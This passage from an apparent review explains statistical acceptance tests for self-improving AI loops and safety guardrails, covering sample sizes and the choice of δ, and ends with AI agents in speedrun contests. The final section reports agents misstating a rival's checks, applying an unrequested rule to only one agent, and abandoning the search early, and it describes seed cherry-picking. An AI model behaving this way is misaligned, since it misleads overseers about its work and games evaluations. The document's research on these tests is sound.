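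By the tenth test, the allowed failure probability is 0.045%, so the gambler needs $2,200 instead of $20. With PACE's stake, reaching that amount takes 19 straight wins instead of eight. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a change with an average gain of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, passed 29% of the time at the 5% level and 5% of the time at the 0.045% level.

It is doubtful whether this extra strictness justifies the loss in performance. In four synthetic settings with 2,000 runs each, SGM accepted a change that was not an improvement in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% when every change was tested at the 5% level. But nearly all of the difference came from changes that had no effect, and SGM ended with lower performance in all four settings.

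In another simulation, the loop adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program. Using only a brief screening test led to a bad acceptance in 76.5% of runs. SGM had none in 2,000 runs but used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at 5% also had none, with slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. These results favour confirming each change on fresh data, but give much less support for dividing one δ over the whole run.

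Wu and colleagues also ran SGM for two rounds on a real image classifier. The first change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from a confirmation set, and SGM accepted it. The second change gained 0.4 points on the development data but lost 0.02 points on new draws, and SGM rejected it.

They also prove that such a loop accepts only a finite number of changes, however long it runs, if there is a fixed limit on the strength of evidence any single test can yield. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a version of the SGM test into a larger coding agent, but leaves open whether the guarantees hold when the agent itself generates the data and evaluations they depend on.

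### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

A developer may tolerate an occasional bad change if most accepted changes are good. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method, TRUST, that limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted changes that make the system worse by at least a stated tolerance. A Seldonian δ does not limit this share.

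TRUST begins with a total budget q. A test with failure probability α uses up

α / (R + 1)

of the budget, where R is the number of changes accepted so far. Every acceptance makes later tests cheaper, because one bad change matters less among many accepted ones. Suppose q is 30% and the loop spends it evenly over 30 rounds. The first test has an α of 1%, so the gambler needs $100. After four acceptances, α is 5% and the gambler needs $20.

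The proof uses the same reasoning. If the loop accepts a bad change after R earlier acceptances, it ends with at least R + 1 accepted changes, so the bad one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of accepted changes that are bad. The loop accepts a bad change with probability at most α, so its expected contribution is at most α/(R + 1). Each test deducts this amount from the budget, and the deductions never total more than q. A language model allocates the budget among proposals, and the guarantee holds even if poor allocations waste some of it.

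The guarantee also depends on an assumption about reused data. TRUST draws its test items from one pool and applies a stricter threshold to items it has used before. The main experiments set the tolerance at ten points and assumed that a change that truly loses ten points still appears to lose at least eight on reused items. Gao and colleagues offer no way to find the right allowance for reuse from data. In their tests on one benchmark, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement was 23% without an allowance, 10% at the default, and zero at three times the default.

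The TRUST experiments used three benchmarks (questions that need several facts, reading comprehension and programming) and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each of the six combinations. On average, 45.59% of the changes that the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement on 300 test items, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The formal guarantee is far weaker than this result, because it allows 30% of accepted changes to lose ten points or more and places no limit on nine-point losses. Two versions of SGM accepted only three changes in total across all their runs.

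### Reusing held-out data by releasing only verdicts

In the example with 20 neutral edits, the verdicts alone inflated the count. REUSE, Sun and colleagues' method, also releases only verdicts, but its tests are strict enough to account for the information in those verdicts.

Suppose the proposer learns only which changes passed on the held-out set. Once its random choices and other data are fixed, the sequence of verdicts determines every candidate it writes. For any one sequence written down in advance, the candidates do not depend on the held-out data, so an ordinary test of them is valid. The real run follows one of these sequences, so if the developer divides δ among all possible sequences, the tests hold for whichever one occurs.

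This works because verdicts allow relatively few sequences. If the loop released exact scores or the result on each request, there would be far too many to cover. Rejections cost little: after 20 rejections there is only one possible history, while after 20 rounds with three acceptances there are 1,140. With one candidate per round, REUSE gives the test in round t, after p acceptances, a failure probability of

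δ / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)],

where C(t − 1, p) counts the possible histories. In round 21 after three acceptances, this is about five in a billion. The required evidence grows much more slowly than that number suggests. A change needs a measured gain of about 5.7 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single test at 5%. The neutral edits would almost never pass. From the third round on, even an edit that won all eight of its contested requests would fail.

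Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest types from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes, and the loop tested them on the same 2,000 items. Over 30 runs, greedy acceptance made about 390 changes, of which 75 brought no gain on a separate set of 50,000 items. REUSE made about 96 changes, all of which brought real gains. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible comparisons also avoided false acceptances, but its final gain was 2.35 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. One likely reason is that REUSE uses most of its δ in the early rounds, when the available improvements are large.

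The guarantee no longer holds if the proposer receives any information beyond the accept-or-reject verdict, such as when a developer reads the failed requests and adjusts the proposer in response.

### Guardrails for each category

The average score can rise even when performance on one kind of task collapses. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) therefore studies loops with a guardrail on every category, such as arithmetic, geometry or refusals of harmful requests. Its rule accepts a change only if the average score rises by at least a set margin and no category's score falls more than a tolerance below a reference. The reference can be the category's score in the current version, its score at the start of the run, or its best score so far (the *record*).

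Small losses can add up when each proposal is compared with the current version. In an example by Hamm and Zhang with two categories and no measurement error, the first category rises from 50% to 80%. Each of the next 25 proposals raises the average by 0.8 points but lowers the first category by 1.9 points, just within the two-point tolerance.

| Reference | First category at the end | Average at the end |
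|---|---|---|
| Current version | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Start of the run | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Record | 78.1% | 45.8% |

Every change passes when it is compared with the current version, yet the category ends 17.5 points below where it started. Testing each product change for non-inferiority to the existing product has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical prediction software, where this gradual decline is called bio-creep.

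A fixed reference limits the total loss, and the proof is short. Suppose no estimate is off by more than a certain error. For any version that the loop has accepted,

true score now ≥ measured score now − error
≥ measured score at the start − tolerance − error
≥ true score at the start − tolerance − 2 × error.

The total loss is therefore at most the tolerance plus twice the error, however many changes are accepted. The same argument limits the fall from the category's best level if the reference is the record, but only the loss from a single change if the reference is the current version.

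The error term can be large. Hamm and Zhang compute it with Hoeffding's inequality, allowing for every category and every decision in the run. For six categories, 300 decisions and a total failure probability of 5%, the error is about 7 points with 1,200 fresh items per category at each decision. With a tolerance of 5 points, a category could lose 19 points without breaking the guarantee. The margin on the average must also exceed measurement error, so changes are hard to accept.

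Hamm and Zhang measured the effect in simulated systems with these settings. The last two columns of the table show the gain with a fixed starting reference, as a share of the gain the same loop would achieve with perfect measurement. Conflict is how often a change that helps one category hurts another.

| Fresh items per category | Margin on the average | Gain kept, moderate conflict | Gain kept, strong conflict |
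|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | almost none | almost none |
| 1,200 | about 5.5 points | 42% | 14% |
| 20,000 | about 1.3 points | 86% | 77% |

With 100 items, the loops accepted one change in 18,000 runs. Across all the simulations with these full margins, none of the 608,743 accepted changes lowered the true average. Individual categories still fell, though, by up to 60 points without a reference and by up to 50 points with the current version as the reference.

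Hamm and Zhang also simulated looser rules that a developer could use with 100 items. These rules use margins of one or two standard errors and lack the guarantee. Under strong conflict, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 40% to 98% of runs with greedy acceptance. Comparing each change with the current version reduced this to 20% to 58% of runs, and using a starting or record reference reduced it to under 1%.

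A language model with four billion parameters then edited its own prompt for six kinds of reasoning task. Each rule was tested in 15 runs of 50 decisions. The score on at least one kind of task fell more than 20 points below its starting value in 13 of the 30 runs without a reference, and in none of the 30 runs with a starting or record reference. In one run, a single edit raised the average score from 39% to 61% but lowered the geometry score from 29% to 8%. All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed them.

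These runs support checking each category, but they can't show that comparing against a fixed reference is better than comparing against the current version, because the 15 runs that used the current version also had no such loss. Those runs accepted only about four changes each, too few for small losses to add up. The evidence that a fixed reference is better comes from the proof and the simulations.

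### Whether statistical tests improve the final result

Researchers disagree about whether a statistical acceptance test leads to a better system at the end of a run. Hu and Tang found no benefit over greedy acceptance, while Gao and colleagues report one for TRUST. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit. It compares the old and new versions question by question, weights each newly broken answer at least as heavily as each newly correct one, and requires the newly correct answers to outweigh the newly broken ones in an exact test. It also caps the share of previously correct answers that a change may break, but the cap is measured against the current version, so losses can still add up over successive changes.

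| Study | Tasks | Items per decision | Runs | Final gain with the test, compared with greedy acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang | Text classification, mathematics | 16, reused | 8 in each of 4 settings | 1.6 to 2.1 points lower for two rules |
| Shawn (PACE) | School mathematics | 40, reused | 5 for each of 2 models | Equal for one model, 20 points higher for the other |
| Gao and colleagues (TRUST) | Question answering, programming | Up to 200, reused | 5 in each of 6 settings | 1.2 points higher |
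| Sun and colleagues (REUSE) | Forest classification | 2,000, reused | 30 | 0.02 points lower |
| Hamm and Zhang (start reference) | Reasoning puzzles | 100 per category, fresh | 15 | 6 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues (SAGE) | Five agent and reasoning benchmarks | Not stated | 20 settings | 8.7 points higher |

Hu and Tang's result comes largely from very small samples. With 16 items, a candidate needs at least five wins and no losses to pass an exact paired test at 5%, which is a measured gain of 31 points. On TREC, where real improvements were available, such a test lowered final accuracy by 7.4 and 12.3 points. The two rules in the table were less strict. One used a pilot run to judge how far to trust a measured gain, and the other chose a candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the rest. Neither shortfall was statistically significant. The study therefore provides little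 evidence about tests with hundreds of items, but it does show that a statistical rule cannot make up for a selection set that is too small.

Averaged over the six settings, the final gain was 24.8 points under TRUST and 23.6 under greedy acceptance. This 1.2-point lead is uncertain, because its standard error is about 0.9 points if the runs are independent, and greedy acceptance was ahead in two settings. PACE's 20-point lead was also within the variation between runs, because greedy acceptance did badly in a few of its five runs.

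SAGE had the highest score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, which is hard to attribute to chance. Most of the gain came from the question-by-question comparison, with its penalty for broken answers, which added 6.2 points on its own. The significance test added another 2.5. The developers tuned SAGE's three settings on held-out data, while greedy acceptance has nothing to tune, and they report no standard errors. Their results are better evidence for penalizing broken answers than for requiring statistical significance.

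Different acceptance rules often produce similar final scores because large improvements pass almost any rule and many false acceptances do little harm. In the forest experiment, greedy acceptance made 75 false acceptances and still matched REUSE's final score. The rules differ more clearly in how the system performs during the run. In the TRUST experiments, the system's true performance under greedy acceptance at some point fell an average of 5.0 points below an earlier level, compared with 0.05 points under TRUST.

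Such falls are most likely when few real improvements remain. Hamm and Zhang tested this by starting from a prompt that already scored 78%. A rule that accepted any measured gain on 50 fresh items per category accepted 120 changes in ten runs, and 54 of them brought no gain. In seven of the ten runs, the average at some point fell more than two points below an earlier level. Requiring a gain of one standard error prevented this in all ten runs, and the final gain was almost the same (3.4 points instead of 3.7). If the loop deploys every accepted version, users experience these temporary falls, and a guardrail has to hold for each version.

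## What the guarantee costs in data and performance

With 1,000 test requests, the lower-bound rule rejects a model with a true answer rate of 91% about 73% of the time, even though the model meets the 90% threshold. The developer can make rejection less likely by testing on more requests, or by training a model to exceed the threshold by a wider margin, though the wider margin reduces performance on the objective.

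### How many requests a test needs

Suppose the threshold is p₀ and the test has n requests. To pass, a model needs a measured rate of about

p₀ + z_δ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where z_δ is 1.645 for a δ of 5%. A model with true rate p reaches this mark with probability w if p lies above it by z_w × √(p(1 − p)/n), where z_w is 0.842 for an 80% chance. Solving for n gives

n = [(z_δ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_w √(p(1 − p))) / (p − p₀)]².

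The denominator is the slack.

| True answer rate | Requests for an 80% chance of passing | Chance of passing with 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | about 5,400 | 27% |
| 92% | about 1,300 | 70% |
| 93% | about 560 | 96% |
| 95% | about 180 | nearly 100% |

Halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. Changing δ or the chance of passing has less effect. For the 92% model, lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the number from 1,300 to about 2,100, and raising the chance of passing from 80% to 95% instead raises it to about 2,200.

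Comparing two models takes more data than testing one against a fixed limit, because both measurements are noisy. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. None of the eight safety test suites Kaur examines is large enough. The widely used AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect such a fall only 23% of the time.

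### The cost in lost performance

If the number of requests is fixed, the same formula gives the true rate the search must reach. Suppose each percentage point of slack lowers the objective by two points, so the refusal rate on harmful requests is two points lower for a model at 91% than for one at 90%.

| Test requests | True rate needed for an 80% chance of passing | Slack | Objective lost |
|---|---|---|---|
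| 1,000 | 92.3% | 2.27 points | 4.5 points |
| 4,000 | 91.2% | 1.16 points | 2.3 points |
| 16,000 | 90.6% | 0.58 points | 1.2 points |

Quadrupling the data halves the loss. The first quadrupling takes 3,000 extra requests and recovers 2.2 points, while the second takes 12,000 and recovers 1.1.

These figures leave out the one run in five that ends with no solution. Suppose a model exactly at the limit would refuse 20 points more harmful requests than the current model, which stays in service if the test fails. The expected gain is then

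chance of passing × (20 − 2 × slack).

With 1,000 requests, the best target is about 92.9%, where the model passes 95% of the time and the expected gain is 13.5 points. The best expected gain rises to 16.3 points with 4,000 requests and 18.0 with 16,000. In total, the guarantee therefore reduces the expected gain by 6.5, 3.7 and 2.0 points respectively. A developer with a lot to gain should aim for more than an 80% chance of passing.

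*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) measures both kinds of loss in a simulation based on New York taxi records. A ride-hailing company chooses which zones get driver incentives. The objective is the number of extra trips, and the guardrail limits the loss of trips in the 46 zones with the longest waits. The paper's method, ESGUARD, proposes plans from half of the company's experimental data and tests them on the other half, with δ at 5%. The table covers the scenario in which incentives draw drivers away only from those 46 zones, so the objective and the guardrail conflict.

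| Length of the experiment | No plan chosen | Average gain (trips per half hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% | 87 |
| 6 months | 26% | 176 |
| 1 year | 12% | 225 |
| 2 years | 4% | 259 |

With six months of data, the best safe candidate plan gained 325 trips on average. If that average also holds for the other lengths of data, each quadrupling of the data cut the shortfall by slightly more than half, from 238 trips to 100 and from 149 to 66.

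Sampling noise caused only part of the shortfall. Many plans would create conditions that the experiment rarely recorded, so ESGUARD has to extrapolate, and it subtracts an allowance for the resulting bias. This allowance halved the gain at three months but reduced it by only 3% at two years. Without the allowance, fewer than 1% of the plans chosen at three or six months were unsafe, so the company would have given up much of the gain for protection it hardly needed. But the company could not have known this in advance. When Kim and colleagues changed how trips responded to nearby incentives, at least one unsafe plan passed in 16 of 600 simulated experiments without the allowance and in none with it.

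### Dividing the data between search and test

Every request used in the search is lost to the test. A larger test lowers the measured rate that a model needs to pass, while a larger search set brings the model closer to its target. Suppose the developer has 1,250 harmless requests and uses n₁ of them only to measure the model while adjusting its training, leaving n₂ for the test. For an overall pass rate of 80%, the search must aim for a slack of

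1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n₂) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

| Share used for the search | Slack needed | Objective lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 20% | 3.1 points | 6.1 points |
| 30% | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 80% | 4.5 points | 9.0 points |

Anything between 20% and 50% works about equally well here. A model that also learns from the search requests needs more of them, because it can overfit.

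Using less of the data to search for a rule also worked better in a published comparison. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) simulated a choice among 2,500 rules for treating users differently. The method returned a rule in 51% of runs when the search used 25% of the data, in 40% when it used 50%, and in 21% when it used 75%. The average gain fell from 0.051 to 0.040 and then 0.018. Because the search only chose among existing rules, the result is weak evidence of how much data training a model requires.

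Default data splits reflect different aims. UMass' tutorial *Safety Test* uses 40% of the data for the search and 60% for the test, but calls this split arbitrary and the best split an open question. For ordinary machine learning, Google Cloud by default uses about 80% for training, 10% for choosing between versions and 10% for the final test. That suits a developer who only wants to estimate performance, but with so little test data, a guarantee requires a larger safety margin.

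Software can also choose the split. Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch* describes a routine that resamples the data, runs the whole algorithm many times for each possible split, and estimates how often the algorithm would return a solution. The routine maximizes the chance of returning a solution rather than the expected gain, so it can favour a split that produces safe but mediocre solutions. Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* describes a tool for measuring how much data the guarantee requires and how it affects performance in a particular application. The tool runs an algorithm many times on increasing amounts of data and plots its safety and performance.

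SNPL uses all the data both to shortlist candidates and to test them, instead of splitting it. It adds random noise to each candidate's bound before shortlisting, so no single observation can change the shortlist much. The shortlist therefore depends little on chance patterns in the data, and SNPL can test it on the same data with a somewhat smaller δ.

In an experiment on text messages to users of a technology company, with 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a policy in 99% of runs, while data splitting and Bonferroni did so in at most 34%. But in the simulation with 2,500 rules, where the effects were larger relative to the noise, SNPL returned a policy in only 20% of runs, fewer than data splitting at any of the three ratios. SNPL is therefore most useful when there are many candidates and the differences between them are hard to measure.

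Other researchers reuse the data and accept a weaker guarantee. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) reports a certificate that uses all the calibration data to gain statistical power. The paper offers an exact guarantee only for a version that splits the data. A developer who cites such a certificate should check which version produced it.

### When certification fails

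A test can refuse a system because no amount of data would help or because the sample is too small. Kotte gives a simple check for the first case, for systems that may decline to answer. Suppose a model is wrong on 24% of all questions, and the limit is 10% errors among the questions it answers. In the best case, every question it declines is one it would have got wrong. Even then, it must decline at least

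(24% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 15.6%

of the questions. A model that is wrong 80% of the time must decline at least 78%. Better bounds and more calibration data cannot lower these figures, and a confidence score that ranks answers poorly raises the share further.

Small samples also keep good systems from being certified. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested 11 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model stated its confidence and passed the question to a human if that confidence was below a cutoff. With 200 calibration questions and δ at 5%, Shen could certify an error rate below 20% for three of the 22 combinations of model and task, and an error rate below 10% for none.

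Many of these refusals were correct, because most of the models were wrong far more than 20% of the time. But Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.8% of 1,271 separate science questions correctly, so its error rate was almost certainly below 10%. To certify that limit with 200 questions and a single cutoff, it could make at most 12 errors, and a model with an 8.2% error rate would make that few only about 16% of the time. Dividing δ among 20 possible cutoffs lowers the maximum to eight errors and the chance of certification to about 1%. Shen would have needed about 1,600 questions for an 80% chance with a single cutoff.

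*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) had even less data. It separates wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones, and each certification set had only 18 to 22 items for measuring the first kind of error. No error limit below 50% passed certification, partly because of the models' accuracy, but even a perfect model could not have certified an error rate below 14% with 20 items and δ at 5%.

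Correcting for many candidates makes small samples even less useful. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that accepts an answer to a mathematics problem only if a translation of it passes the proof checker Lean and the proofs cover enough of the model's sampled answers. With 151 calibration problems, 125 possible acceptance rules and an error limit of 15%, the Bonferroni correction certified no rule in any of 20 random splits of the data. Choosing one rule on separate data and testing only that one certified a rule in 12 of the 20 splits.

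The difference comes from how many error-free answers each test needs. Bonferroni divides the 5% δ among 125 rules, so a rule needs at least 49 accepted answers without an error, whereas a single test at the full 5% needs 19. Lean proved an answer for only 28% of the problems, or about 42 of the 151, so Bonferroni would usually have failed even if every proved answer had been right. A better translator then raised the share of problems with a proved answer to 79%, and Bonferroni succeeded in 17 of the 20 divisions, a bigger improvement in certification than changing the statistical method had produced.

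Guaranteeing an error limit for each group separately requires dividing the data again. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, limit the error rate within each topic and difficulty level as well as overall. On a set of science questions, this lowered the share of questions that two models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with a single overall limit. If the error limit is 10% and five groups share a δ of 5% equally, each group needs at least 44 answered questions, even if every answer is right.

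The number of prompts needed to detect failures soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. The largest suite Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A system that fails once in 10,000 prompts has an 81% chance of passing all of them. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 prompts, or about 300,000 if the system fails once in 100,000.

### Ways to lower the cost

The next table shows how other choices change the test of a 92% model, for the same 80% chance of passing.

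| Test | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, δ = 5% | about 1,300 |
| Hoeffding, δ = 5% | about 5,300 |
| Clopper–Pearson, δ = 10% | about 940 |
| Clopper–Pearson, δ = 20% | about 580 |
| Betting test that can stop early, δ = 5% | about 900 on average |

**A tighter bound** requires only some extra computation, so it should come first. For yes/no results, replacing Hoeffding with Clopper–Pearson cuts the number of test cases needed to a quarter. The reduction is larger for graded scores that vary little. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and two points of slack, Hoeffding needs about 4,300 cases, while a bound as narrow as the normal approximation needs about 155. In Kotte's experiments, the variance-adaptive betting bound helped most when data were scarce. With a tenth of the calibration data, it certified 4.2% of the combinations, compared with 1.1% for Hoeffding.

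**Stopping early** saves requests when the result is already clear. In the table, the gambler stakes 20% of the money on each answer, accepts the model at $20 and gives up at about $0.21. The test takes about 600 requests on average for a model at exactly 90%. But some runs need far more than 1,300, so the saving isn't certain and the developer must have a larger supply ready.

**Pairing** reduces the data needed when the guardrail limits how much worse a new model may be than an older one. In the earlier comparison of two models on the same 1,000 requests, an unpaired test would have needed about three times as many requests for the same precision. Planning formulas often ignore pairing. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that it takes about 185 cases to show that a model acting as a safety judge changes its verdict 10% of the time instead of 5%. It calls this figure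 conservative because the formula ignores the correlation between repeated judgements of the same case. But the formula also treats the 5% as exactly known, which makes the figure too low, so a small pilot run is a safer way to estimate how many cases are needed.

A more revealing test is often the only practical option for rare failures. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attack then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure would in a test to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. These success rates are illustrative, and the developer has to measure the actual ones. If the attackers break acceptable models as often as unsafe ones, a failed attack provides no evidence of safety.

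**A larger δ** also saves data, but unlike the other changes it does so by allowing more false passes.

### Choosing δ

The right δ depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false rejection. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be a bad model just below 90% or a good one at 92%, and a false pass does L times as much harm as a false rejection. To minimize the expected harm, the developer should accept the model if the observed count is at least L times as likely for the good model as for the bad one. With k answers in 1,000 requests, that means

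(0.92/0.90)ᵏ × (0.08/0.10)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≥ L.

| Harm of a false pass, relative to a false rejection | Answers required out of 1,000 | Resulting δ | Chance that the 92% model passes | The same chance with 4,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 911 | 13% | 87% | 99% |
| 4 times | 916 | 5% | 70% | 97% |
| 10 times | 920 | 2% | 53% | 96% |
| 100 times | 930 | under 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

The usual 5% is therefore right in this example if a false pass is about four times as harmful as a false rejection. If a false pass is 100 times as harmful, the developer should use a far smaller δ and collect more data, because with only 1,000 requests the stricter test would usually block the good model too.

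The best δ also falls as the test grows. With 4,000 requests and a harm ratio of four, it is about 0.6%, because a test that large lets the developer avoid nearly all false passes without rejecting many good models. If δ stayed at 5%, the extra data would only reduce false rejections.

Kaur derives the same kind of rule for deciding whether a clean test is strong enough evidence to release a model. That rule also multiplies the harm ratio by the prior odds that the model is unsafe. If nine in ten candidates are unsafe, a false pass with a harm ratio of 4 calls for the same strictness as one with a harm ratio of 36 at even odds. A search that often ends just outside the limit therefore needs a smaller δ than one that usually produces safe models.

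### Whether strict tests block useful improvements

Critics of strict tests can point to large losses in performance. In the ride-hailing simulation with six months of data, a point-estimate check gained an average of 307 trips, compared with 176 for ESGUARD. The developer of the fine-tune may lose a real safety improvement when a model with a 91% answer rate fails the test. If harm rises smoothly as the answer rate falls, it makes little sense to reject most models at 91% to keep out those at 89.9%.

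This argument holds when harm changes gradually, but it mainly supports moving the threshold. If the developer would accept 89%, the limit should be 89%. With the same 1,000 requests and δ at 5%, a model at 91% then passes about 65% of the time instead of 27%, and one at 92% passes 94% of the time. The developer still has strong evidence that an accepted model is not below 89%. Keeping the limit at 90% and accepting weak evidence would leave the developer unsure how bad an accepted model might be.

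The point-estimate check gets its higher gain partly by choosing plans that break the limit, which is a problem when the limit itself matters, as with a legal requirement or a promise to users. In the simulation, 16% of the plans it chose violated the guardrail, compared with 0.06% for ESGUARD.

The developer can also plan in advance for a second attempt after a rejection. If each attempt uses 1,000 fresh requests and a δ of 2.5%, a 92% model passes the first attempt 58% of the time and at least one of the two 82% of the time, and the total risk of a false pass is still at most 5%. The main drawback of a strict test is then delay. But if the existing system is doing harm, a false rejection may be nearly as bad as a false pass, and the calculation above gives a δ well over 5%.

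## Statistical thresholds in research done by AI agents

AI agents now propose and test changes to training recipes hundreds of times against a fixed limit. Several public projects specify how much evidence a result needs, and their logs record how agents behave when they must pass a statistical test to improve their score.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The objective is training time, and the guardrail metric is validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text and must not exceed 3.28. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human.

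Because the loss varies with the random seed, *modded-nanogpt* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) requires each new record to include enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss is at most 3.28. This means that the 99% upper confidence bound on the mean loss (δ = 0.01) must not exceed 3.28. Each run counts as one observation because the limit applies to the training recipe rather than to any single run.

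Three students at Yale set a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026. One of them, djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, puts the standard deviation between seeds at about 0.0014. With eight runs, the t bound requires the mean to be below 3.28 by

2.998 × 0.0014 / √8 = 0.0015,

so it must be 3.2785 or lower.

The students' measurements also show how much training time this slack adds. Shortening the previous record from 1,440 training steps to 1,410 saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.00375. At that rate, each step removed saves about 0.055 seconds and raises the loss by 0.000125.

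| Runs | Mean loss must be at most | Steps given up | Seconds given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2744 | 45 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.2777 | 19 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.2785 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 3.2792 | 6 | 0.3 |

The new record was only about 0.6 seconds faster than the old one, and proving compliance with eight runs adds that much training time back. Doing more runs is the easier way to pass, since each takes under two minutes of training.

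The students' first change to the model's attention layers gave an average loss of 3.28155, with every seed just over the limit. A second version lowered the loss to about 3.275, and they used the margin below the limit to shorten the schedule by 30 steps. The shortened version averaged 3.27865 over ten runs, which gives p ≈ 0.0014 against the limit. Ten runs of the previous record on the same machine averaged 3.27941, which would have failed the test (p ≈ 0.11), although that machine had different GPUs from the contest's.

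The rule requires no statistical evidence for a submission that only makes the code run faster, without changing what the model learns, because its loss should stay the same. Records 22 to 25 used this exemption. The holder of record 24 later tested them and found that records 23 and 24, and very probably the other two, had an average loss of 3.281, too high to pass. Jordan suspects the cause was an untested change he made to some numerical constants while re-timing an older record. He let all four records stand.

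### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf challenge asked for the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes and trains in under ten minutes on eight GPUs. Size and time can be measured almost exactly, so here the statistical test applies to the objective, which is the model's loss. A record submission must beat the current record's loss by at least 0.005 nats and include enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the improvement is that large.

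An entrant therefore has to measure an improvement of more than 0.005. If the seeds varied as much as in the speedrun and the old record's loss were known exactly, an entrant would need a measured improvement of 0.0065 with eight runs, or 0.0106 with three. The fixed minimum also prevents a long series of tiny records, each of which might be due to luck. However, it excludes a real improvement of 0.004, no matter how many runs support it.

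The challenge copied the speedrun's exemption for pure speed improvements. Entrants can tune settings over many runs but may be disqualified for brute-forcing seeds. The seed rule is hard to enforce from a submission alone. One *Record* (2026) reports a five-seed mean with a standard deviation of 0.0007 bits per byte, and its seeds include 1, 42 and 1234. Those are common choices, but readers can't tell from five results whether the entrant ran more seeds and left them out.

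OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that many entrants used AI agents, which made submissions harder to review and score. OpenAI itself reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard. Rerunning a submission is the most direct way to check for cherry-picked seeds, because luck doesn't carry over to new runs.

### Ten thousand runs by two agents

The company Prime Intellect gave two agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7, two weeks on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initialization and some other settings. Claude reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* lists 10,428 runs, 8,224 by Codex and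 2,204 by Claude.

A result had to clear a noise threshold, which Prime Intellect describes as a guard against seed hacking. The agents' status tables report a margin for each result, which appears to be

(3.28 − mean loss) × √(number of runs),

with 0.004 as the minimum. On this reading, a recipe with 2,950 steps had a margin of 0.00439 over 31 runs, and one with 2,949 steps had 0.00446 over eight. Both agents had shortened training until little more than the required margin remained.

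The threshold also led Claude to reject some results. About 46 hours into its first session, Claude retried a candidate labelled ts3025, apparently a 3,025-step schedule, with new seeds. In its log, it called the reseed "a lottery", then recorded the candidate as blocked by the noise floor and kept the earlier recipe. Claude stopped there rather than drawing more seeds until a batch passed. But it also stopped looking for a better recipe, declared the search exhausted, and sat idle for two and a half hours until a user told it to continue.

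Other changes were too small to judge. The summary of the agents' best recipes marks two components as borderline, and both agents tended to add components without removing old ones. A thorough round of removals later improved Claude's record by about 20 steps, because some accepted components were harmful. A test of the whole recipe can't detect this, since the recipe can still meet the limit if a strong component offsets a harmful one.

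The agents' reports about the evidence were less reliable than the test. Claude wrongly stated that Codex had done no multi-seed checks during one phase of the experiment because it had searched for the wrong file names, and it corrected itself after a challenge. A Claude agent that monitored progress listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had the eight-run result at 2,949. The monitor explained that Codex had not committed the result to the repository, but nobody had set that condition, and the monitor had not applied it to Claude's results. Neither error produced a false pass, but both show why the system that launches runs should also count them.

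### Eighteen models under a fixed test

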